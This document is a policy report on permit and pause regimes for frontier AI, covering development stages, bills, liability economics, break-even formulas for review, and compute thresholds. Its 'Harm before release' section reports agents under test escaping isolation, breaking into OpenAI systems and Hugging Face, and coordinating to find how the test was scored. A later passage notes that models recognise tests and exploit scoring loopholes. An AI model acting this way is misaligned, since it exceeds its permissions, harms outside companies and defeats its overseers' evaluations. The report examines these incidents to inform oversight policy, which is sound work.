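# Pause and Permit Regimes for Frontier AI: Independent Safety Review Before Capability Thresholds

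## What pauses and permits are

A pause or permit regime for frontier AI is a set of rules that bars a developer from taking a defined step, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, until someone outside the company has examined the evidence that it is safe to proceed. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. Governments already apply similar rules to new medicines and nuclear reactors.

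The idea is about as old as public interest in chatbots. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS, and senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley drew up a licensing plan. But California's governor vetoed the strictest state bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024, and the second Trump administration began removing AI rules. Interest returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly explored a government review before release.

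### The life of a frontier model

A permit has to apply to something a developer does. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides development into hardware, training and deployment. Dividing it into seven stages shows more points where a rule could require approval.

In the first stage, planning, the developer decides how large a model to build and secures the chips, electricity and building. Someone other than the developer might need a permit at this stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would then apply for one to train a model inside it. In March, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator behind several of the stricter proposals, introduced a bill that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026).

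In pre-training, developers start with a model made of random numbers and train it on enormous amounts of data until it can write software or pass a bar exam. They can count the arithmetic operations this takes, so a rule can apply above a compute threshold, a set number of operations used as a proxy for capability. Smith favors stepping in this early because a rival state may steal the model from a badly secured training cluster before any rule about release applies.

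In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can gain abilities that it lacked after pre-training, so a check between the two stages may miss them. Developers can also repeat reinforcement learning on a model already on sale, so the drafters of a permit rule must decide whether another round needs new approval.

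Internal deployment is a company's own use of its model, before or without a public release. Staff may use the model to build the next one, and if AI systems come to do most of that work, researchers call the result recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. Anthropic has already delayed the internal deployment of one of its models, as the Romanian outlet Digi24 reported in *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

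Next, some developers release the model to a few chosen customers. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the government invites developers to give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The public usually waits longer, because general release tends to come after the partner phase, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

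General release makes the model available to anyone through a website or a programming interface. Several permit proposals require approval at this stage. The developer still runs the model on machines it controls or rents, and can restrict it or take it down.

A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model, as with Meta's Llama models, and nobody can recall the copies. A permit for releasing weights therefore works only if developers must get it before publication.

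A legislature can choose more than one of these points. Smith describes a single licence that a developer must obtain before training and then keep, separate licences for each stage, and a licence for deployment alone that also sets conditions on how the developer trained the model. Under the last option, a developer could train a model without a licence, but one that neglected security during training would be unable to sell the finished model.

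A licence can also apply to the company rather than the model. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which Broadband Breakfast described in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies to get a federal charter, have it reapproved every ten years, and get separate approval for high-risk systems before releasing them.

### Telling permits and pauses from other rules

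A permit regime forbids a defined step in developing or releasing a model until an authority has approved it. A conditional pause halts defined work when a stated trigger occurs and ends when stated conditions are met. Under a permit regime, the step is prohibited by default and the authority lifts the prohibition one application at a time, whereas a pause interrupts work that was lawful until the trigger occurred.

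Many other rules look similar to pauses and permits because they involve the same safety documents and often the same testers. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who may act while a decision is pending. For example, a developer might have a finished model while the official responsible for its file is ill or has forty other files to review.

| Rule | What it requires of the developer | While nobody has decided |
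|---|---|---|
| Permit | Get approval before a defined step | The developer waits |
| Conditional pause | Stop defined work when the trigger occurs | The work stays stopped |
| Notification | Tell an authority about the step | The developer goes ahead |
| Published safety plan | Write down risks and safeguards, and publish them | The developer goes ahead |
| Periodic audit | Let an outsider check its practices at intervals | The developer goes ahead |
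| Emergency order | Stop or restrict a model when the government orders it | The developer goes ahead until the order arrives |
| Liability | Pay for harm if a court finds it responsible | The developer goes ahead at its own risk |
| Ban | Never take the step | Nobody may act, and no official can approve it |

Most of the laws American states have passed fall in the middle of this table. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, and found that all of them call for a safety plan, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the plan. They differ over outside checks. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, while the final California and New York laws only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

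An emergency order can stop a model as completely as the refusal of a permit, but the government has to establish the danger first, whereas a permit applicant has to satisfy the authority. Doubt therefore counts against release under a permit system but leaves the model running under an emergency power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress is more demanding, because the Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The developer could presumably carry on until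 the judge ruled.

Lawyers often sort these tools by whether they act before or after harm. Liability is the standard example of a rule that acts afterwards. Somebody gets hurt and sues, and a court decides who pays. Liability also helps slightly to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Smith traces support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to leave to rules that act afterwards.

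Acting before harm is different from requiring permission, though people who argue about "regulation before the fact" often conflate the two. Safety plans and audits both come before harm, but neither requires anyone's approval. Emergency powers can apply before or after harm, depending on how they are drafted. The FRONTIER Act's order responds to a danger that has not yet caused harm, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act, another House proposal, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

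Unlike a permit, a ban has no application procedure, but somebody still has to decide what it covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* observes that regulators would then have to judge when improvement across many skills had gone too far.

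The same bill also combines a pause with a permit. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and such systems would then need federal approval before deployment, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune them, and developers could not deploy any they had not yet released, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

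Developers could shorten the wait for a permit by bringing better evidence, but no evidence about a particular model would shorten the pause, because its end depends on Congress funding a department and the department hiring people. The wording of that condition could therefore greatly affect how long the pause lasts. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has the pause last until the regulator is "up and running" with clear rules and review processes. The Standard's account of the House bill has it last until the department is fully staffed, in which case a few hard-to-fill vacancies could prolong it indefinitely.

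### Three hard cases

Some arrangements do not fit the table neatly, such as a voluntary test that no company dares refuse. Executive Order 14409 states that its model-testing section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, a developer may release a model before the government has decided whether it approves. But on 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model widely after the administration gave what the news site Axios described as a green light.

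The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as a de facto licence, and argues that OpenAI had seen the government use export controls two weeks earlier to take Anthropic's models off the market. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases.

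OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the request changed its plans, but it doesn't establish why the company complied. The think tank inferred the motive from the timing. Fenwick mentions a more ordinary pressure, that the federal government is a large customer. Whatever the motive, the GPT-5.6 launch meets the practical test for a permit because the developer waited for an official, but it doesn't meet the definition, which requires a rule that forbids the step. Under a real permit regime, a company can look up which models need approval and what the authority must consider. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns.

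Another awkward arrangement is a permit that the law grants automatically if the reviewer misses the deadline. Suppose the reviewer has 60 days and silence counts as approval. The developer must wait until day 60, as under any permit, but on day 61 it may act even if nobody has decided. The rule then works like a notification requirement with a waiting period. Lawyers use the term "default rule" for what the law says happens when the reviewer misses the deadline. A slow reviewer delays the developer if the default is refusal, but lets models through without a completed review if the default is approval.

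The nearest current proposal is Amodei's. It would bar a new frontier model from helping to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend the period, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Anthropic* (2026). The newspaper adds that the company will try a 14-day version on itself. The wait would apply only to that use, leaving the model's release to other rules. Amodei wants the time partly for longer safety tests, so the wait would have some effect even if no regulator reviewed the model. How closely the proposal resembles a permit depends on the power to extend the wait. A regulator who could renew it without limit or reasons would in effect hold a veto.

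The last case is a company's promise to pause that the company itself can rewrite. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made comparable statements. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders has collected these statements in arguing for his bill. On paper they are conditional pauses, with a trigger and a condition for resuming, but the company judges whether the trigger has occurred and can change it once it becomes burdensome. The advocacy group ARI asserts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Companies can change published promises too, and developers regularly update the safety plans that CSIS studied.

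Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. This is a real pause while it lasts, but it is not independent, because nobody outside the company can require Anthropic to continue it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No United States statute requires a permit to train or release a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but according to ARI, no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. At the federal level, testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Six companies have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December under an accord with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act remains in committee, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new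 Congress convenes in January, with Democrats controlling both chambers under a Republican president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Three House members from both parties have outlined, but not yet introduced, a SAFE AI Act with "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jayapal's charter plan is also a framework without a bill.

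## Why require review in advance

The argument for requiring a permit depends on four claims. First, AI could do harm too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make developers careful enough. Second, a model can do harm before it goes on sale. Third, competition makes each developer less careful than it would choose to be without rivals. Fourth, an outside reviewer can tell dangerous models from safe ones often enough to justify the wait.

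Supporters often argue by analogy with other industries. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and sell them without waiting for government approval. Plenty of dangerous products go on sale without a permit, so supporters need to explain why AI should require one, as nuclear reactors do.

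### Harm too large to pay for

The usual reason for requiring review in advance comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works less well when companies can't pay or victims don't sue. But companies usually know their products better than officials do, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to run because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs (Shavell 2012), while a regulator has to check companies that never hurt anyone.

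Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how liability falls short. Suppose a company spends x on safety, r(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and an accident does harm h. Society does best if the company minimises x + r(x)·h. A company that cares only about lawsuits minimises something smaller:

x + r(x)·q·min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues and y is everything the company owns. The term is min(h, y), the lesser of h and y, because nobody can collect more than the company owns.

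Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the company has $100 billion, and victims are certain to sue. The company stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce the damages it expects to pay by only a dollar. That dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm, nine of which would fall on other people. If victims sued only half the time, the company would stop when another dollar would still prevent twenty dollars of expected harm.

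Regulation also has a weakness in the model: the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe companies then spend too much on safety and dangerous ones too little. Shavell finds that regulation works better than liability when companies own little compared with the harm they might do, when they are likely to escape lawsuits, or when they are similar enough for one standard to fit. Often the two work best together, because liability pushes the riskier companies beyond the standard, which lets the regulator set it lower. But if the companies' assets are small enough, liability adds nothing.

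This argument supports safety rules in general, and a permit is only one kind. A legislature could instead publish a standard and fine companies that break it. However, a bankrupt company can't pay a fine any more than it can pay damages, which gives some support to checking before the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) supports this more loosely. It favours stronger liability for AI developers but concedes that liability acts too late to prevent every harm and needs regulation alongside it.

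One reply is that AI companies are rich. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most a company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it by raising more money, but several start-ups probably couldn't. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that a lack of assets isn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash.

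He is probably right about $20 billion, and his figures date from mid-2025, when the start-ups were smaller. But $20 billion is what insurers will cover, and a model could do far more damage than that. A $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of any of the four large technology companies. It would also use up most of the roughly $1.1 trillion surplus that American property and casualty insurers hold against every other kind of disaster.

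Trout's own remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the main developers jointly own. An insurer with money at stake would have a reason to inspect the developers. This might provide an outside check without a government veto, though he accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction.

Legislators can also weaken liability. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported that in April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm. It would protect developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For a developer that was careless but not reckless, this would push q in Shavell's formula towards zero.

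### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models reached the internet despite OpenAI's attempts to prevent it. Over several days they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and gained full control of one research cluster. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

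The evaluation group METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a six-day investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. The account of their motives is less certain than the message count, because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and describe those tools as often unreliable.

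Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's technical report, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

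A permit for public release would have done nothing here, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model. A rule would have had to cover training or internal use. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, believes that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, according to a news story on the website of the advocacy group Encode.

But opponents can point out that the agents escaped during a safety test, in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to find out what they could do. They can argue that a law requiring more testing would create more opportunities for escape. To prevent that, a reviewer would need to check how the developer isolates a model before the test starts, much as a biosafety officer checks a laboratory before anyone opens the sample. It is unclear whether such a check would have prevented the escape in July. Somebody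 at OpenAI had already seen warning signs in May, and an outside reviewer would have needed to hear about them and understand them better than the company did.

The damage was also far from catastrophic. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training afterwards. The breach shows that a model can harm outsiders before release, without anyone telling it to.

### Competition between developers

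A permit requirement could help careful developers by removing the penalty for waiting. Suppose two companies have nearly finished similar models, and each would like another month of testing. If only one waits, it may lose customers to the other, so both skip the month, even though both might have accepted a rule that made them take it.

Trout includes this race for market share among the pressures that distort the industry's safety spending. Another is that safety research is expensive but rivals can use the results without paying for them. A third is that an AI disaster comparable to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island would hurt every developer's reputation, so the careless developer would bear only part of the damage.

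Most of the support for this step is theoretical, and some company behaviour is evidence against it. Nobody has measured how many weeks of testing companies cut because of competition. Anthropic restricted Mythos and postponed training its next model while its rivals were free to continue. Evidently a company can resist competitive pressure, at least when it has enough money and customers to absorb a delay.

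Competition can also reward safety. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably buy a different model next time. Trout accepts this for ordinary product faults and expects outside pressure to bring little benefit in those cases. The argument does not hold for an attack on a power grid, because the victims may never have been the developer's customers and so cannot switch to a competitor.

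The permit itself might reduce competition, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many more customers than a start-up can. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Daniel Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute predicts significant harm to innovation and competition, with little gain in security. Sexton supports mandatory review but shares the worry about competition, and would design the rules so that they do not deter responsible rivals. But no American permit can bind a foreign developer that stays out of the American market, so the race could continue abroad.

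### Whether a reviewer can tell

Tests before release already change what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after such tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The companies ran the process themselves, so the episode is better evidence that testing is useful than that outside reviewers would improve on it. The tests had failed to show that the models were safe, without showing that they were dangerous. Because a permit system counts doubt against the developer, similar results could lead a reviewer to refuse many harmless models.

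Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often recognise that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the scoring. A dangerous ability could therefore stay hidden until after release. METR's work at OpenAI is more encouraging, since three outsiders learned a great deal about an extremely complicated event. But they were trying to explain a known attack, and OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to provide records missing from their earlier visits. A reviewer looking for an unknown flaw would have a harder task, probably against a deadline.

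Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wants developers to keep monitoring and modifying models after release. The story on Encode's site raises the possibility that official approval would make developers less careful about doing so. Sexton's answer is to treat clearance as provisional and continue the checks afterwards.

Advance review can be useful even if reviewers sometimes make mistakes. Catching half of the dangerous models could be very valuable if wrongly delaying or blocking safe ones does little harm. Much of the opposition to permits comes from people who think it would do a lot of harm.

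### The case for leaving models free

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the technology think tank ITIF, accepts that models such as Mythos create legitimate cybersecurity concerns. But in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) rejects government approval as the answer. On this view, the public would wait longer for useful models without getting any extra protection.

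Critics of advance review often cite medicine. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withholds promising drugs from patients out of excessive caution. It warns that officials would likewise block an AI service that could save lives because it might one day give bad advice. Officials do have an incentive to be too cautious, since one who approves a harmful product can expect a hearing, while people who would have benefited from a refused product may never know it existed. But a blocked AI model would belong to a company with money and lobbyists, which would surely complain.

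Officials could also refuse a model for reasons unrelated to safety. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects an FDA-style approver to punish companies out of political favour, and considers this power especially dangerous over a product that people use to express themselves. Sexton shares the concern. He says the June order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market resulted from another company's report about one weakness, with no systematic comparison between Fable 5 and similar models. He sees this as a reason to write a permit law with clear criteria, since the government can already block models without one, whereas Cato sees the risk of abuse as a reason to give officials less power.

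Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt it. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse, than into restricting models. A request for a persuasive email often gives a model no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud across millions of messages. They also worry that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of the technology, so that one failure could affect everybody.

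Resilience is a strong defense against scams but a weaker one against a new pathogen, because mail filters are much quicker to update than hospitals. Building resilience can also take time, which a review may provide. Sexton would release models in tiers, starting with the defenders of critical infrastructure, so they can repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor could support that kind of head start without accepting a general power to forbid release.

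The Trump administration's stated position is closer to Castro's. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any permit requirement for developing, distributing or releasing models, according to the Center for American Progress.

### When review pays

These disagreements are partly about quantities, so it helps to write them down. Review is worth having for a given model when

p·d·H > C + (1 − p)·f·L

On the left, p is the chance that the model has a catastrophic flaw, d is the chance that review catches it, and H is the harm the flaw would do. Their product is the average harm that review prevents. On the right, C is the cost of the review and the delay. The other term is the average loss from false alarms, where 1 − p is the chance that the model is safe, f is the chance that the reviewer blocks a safe model, and L is what society loses as a result.

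In a purely illustrative case, d is 50%, H is $1 trillion, C is $0.2 billion, f is 10% and L is $10 billion. If one model in a hundred has a catastrophic flaw, review prevents $5 billion of expected harm at a cost of about $1.2 billion. If only one in a thousand does, review prevents $0.5 billion at nearly the same cost, and society would be better off without it. The expected harm prevented equals the cost when p is about 0.24%, or roughly one model in 420.

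The break-even point moves a long way when the other numbers change.

| Change to the illustration | Review pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| Review and delay cost $2 billion | 0.6% |
| Reviewer catches only 10% of flaws | 1.2% |
| Reviewer blocks only 1% of safe models | 0.06% |
| A wrongly blocked model costs society $100 billion | 2.0% |
| A catastrophe costs $100 billion | 2.4% |
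| Reviewer catches 90% of flaws but blocks half of safe models | 0.57% |

The last row describes a strict reviewer, who refuses a permit whenever doubt remains and so prevents more disasters but also blocks more good models. With these numbers, the strict reviewer does better than the original one, with its 50% and 10%, only if p is above about 1%. People should therefore want a strict reviewer if they think catastrophic flaws are common, but a lenient one or none if they think such flaws are rare.

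Nobody can measure p, d or H. No frontier model has caused a trillion-dollar disaster, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often one happens. Flaws that reviewers miss stay hidden until they do harm, so nobody can count the share that reviewers catch. Economists could roughly estimate L from what customers pay and how long a block lasts. They could learn something about f if blocked models later proved harmless, although a year without harm would not prove that a model had been safe.

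C is the easiest to estimate. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. Even if $100 million were spent on a single model, that would be half of the $0.2 billion in the illustration, so delay would account for much of the cost. A short delay with a fixed end would keep both C and L down.

The formula also leaves things out. It counts a flaw as caught only if the developer would otherwise have missed or ignored it, so review is worth less when the developer is careful. It assumes that blocking a model prevents the harm, which is false if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a week later. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, d is zero if the review takes place just before public release. If H is human extinction, almost any p above zero seems to justify almost any delay, so the formula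 is no longer useful and people have to decide how much weight to give a disaster whose probability they are guessing.

Most AI models have no realistic chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss. Reviewing all of them would mean paying C and risking a false alarm thousands of times for very little protection. A permit law therefore needs a cheap way to pick out the few models for which p might be high enough to justify review, before anyone has run the expensive tests that would help estimate p.

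## Which thresholds trigger a review

Legislators and companies use five kinds of trigger to pick out models for review: the computation used in training, the money a developer spends or earns, the model's measured abilities, how much AI research it can do, and a report that something has gone wrong. In general, the triggers that apply earliest reveal the least about how dangerous a model is.

| Trigger | When a developer knows it | How a developer might avoid it | Where it appears |
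|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Train a small model on a bigger one's answers | EU AI Act (10<sup>25</sup> operations); Senate bill S. 2938 (10<sup>26</sup>) |
| Training cost or revenue | Cost before training, revenue from past accounts | Move the training to a separate company | Several American state bills |
| Measured capability | During training at the earliest | Test half-heartedly | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies |
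| Automation of AI research | From tests, or once staff have used the model | Choose a convenient list of tasks | OpenAI's self-improvement levels |
| Reported incident | After something goes wrong | Avoid looking, or keep quiet | Reporting rules in New York, California and the EU |

### Counting operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers of these models have extra duties but don't need a permit. S. 2938, a 2025 bill from senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would set its threshold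 at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same number as in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

A developer can estimate the count before training starts. For a typical language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

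Suppose a model has 5×10<sup>11</sup> active parameters and is trained on 2×10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Training it takes 6 × 5×10<sup>11</sup> × 2×10<sup>13</sup> = 6×10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is six times the European threshold but 60% of the one in S. 2938, so the model would be covered by the European rules but not by the Senate bill.

The estimate should count only active parameters. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) gives the formula for some dense models, which use every parameter for each token. Other models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use only some of theirs. If the model in the example had 2×10<sup>12</sup> parameters in total, someone who used the total by mistake would get 2.4×10<sup>26</sup> and conclude that the model crossed both thresholds.

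A regulator can check the answer by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Twenty thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would finish the example in about 70 days. That many chips use so much electricity that they would be hard to hide from the power supplier.

The Commission lets developers choose their own method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9×10<sup>24</sup> may therefore have used 1.17×10<sup>25</sup>. This error doesn't matter for a model far from the threshold, but a developer close to it has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

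### What the formula leaves out

Developers usually apply the formula only to pre-training, so the result leaves out reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning added 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations to the example, the total would be 1.1×10<sup>26</sup>, enough to bring the model under S. 2938.

The European guidance closes much of this gap by having developers count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (text that a model generates for training). A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge, and the training of reward models, which score the main model's attempts. S. 2938 has no comparable counting rules.

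Computation at the time of use is a harder problem because a developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it try a problem 50 times and keep the best answer, without adding to the training count. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the European, American and British regimes and finds that none imposes duties based on this computation. Ansari imagines an ability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations but takes only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model uses more computation on each question. This hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, but a much smaller one could still bring a model from the American threshold to below the European one.

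Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The Commission does not require developers to count the teacher's training. At DistilBERT's ratio, a teacher trained with 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations could have a student trained with 6×10<sup>24</sup>, which would escape the European presumption. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for a frontier model.

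A developer can also start from somebody else's finished model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU has a partial remedy for these problems because, as CSIS notes, it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk directly, though officials would first have to know about the model.

### How the line drifts

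Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 3.3×10<sup>25</sup> in a year, 1.1×10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and less than 10<sup>25</sup> about five weeks later. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold reduction takes about 15 months. In general, it takes log 10 / log g years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

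Estimates of g vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models from many different benchmarks on one scale of ability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computation raises ability, and attributed the remaining progress to better software. Their central estimate of g is sixfold, but the three generations separately gave about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why the last was so different.

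Epoch AI found published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's author guesses tenfold, a figure meant to include training after pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, and its author expects perhaps a twentyfold drop over the next year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a pooled rate of about 2.5-fold. That estimate mostly concerns the cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to how fast a training threshold drifts.

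| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Range | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> to become 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

The last column uses the central estimates. At the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, the line doesn't move, and at the high end, a tenfold fall takes seven months.

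A single yearly rate may also be the wrong measure of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, ten years of progress might reduce the computation needed only twentyfold, whereas an earlier estimate for the field was 22,000-fold. If that is right, a small developer gains less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. But the paper's experiments only went up to about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, one ten-millionth of the European threshold.

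Whether legislators should raise or lower a training-compute threshold over time depends on which models they want to review. If a particular ability is dangerous no matter who has it, they should lower the threshold every year, because smaller and smaller training runs will produce that ability. To review only the leading few models, they would have to raise it. Developers keep increasing the size of their largest runs, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

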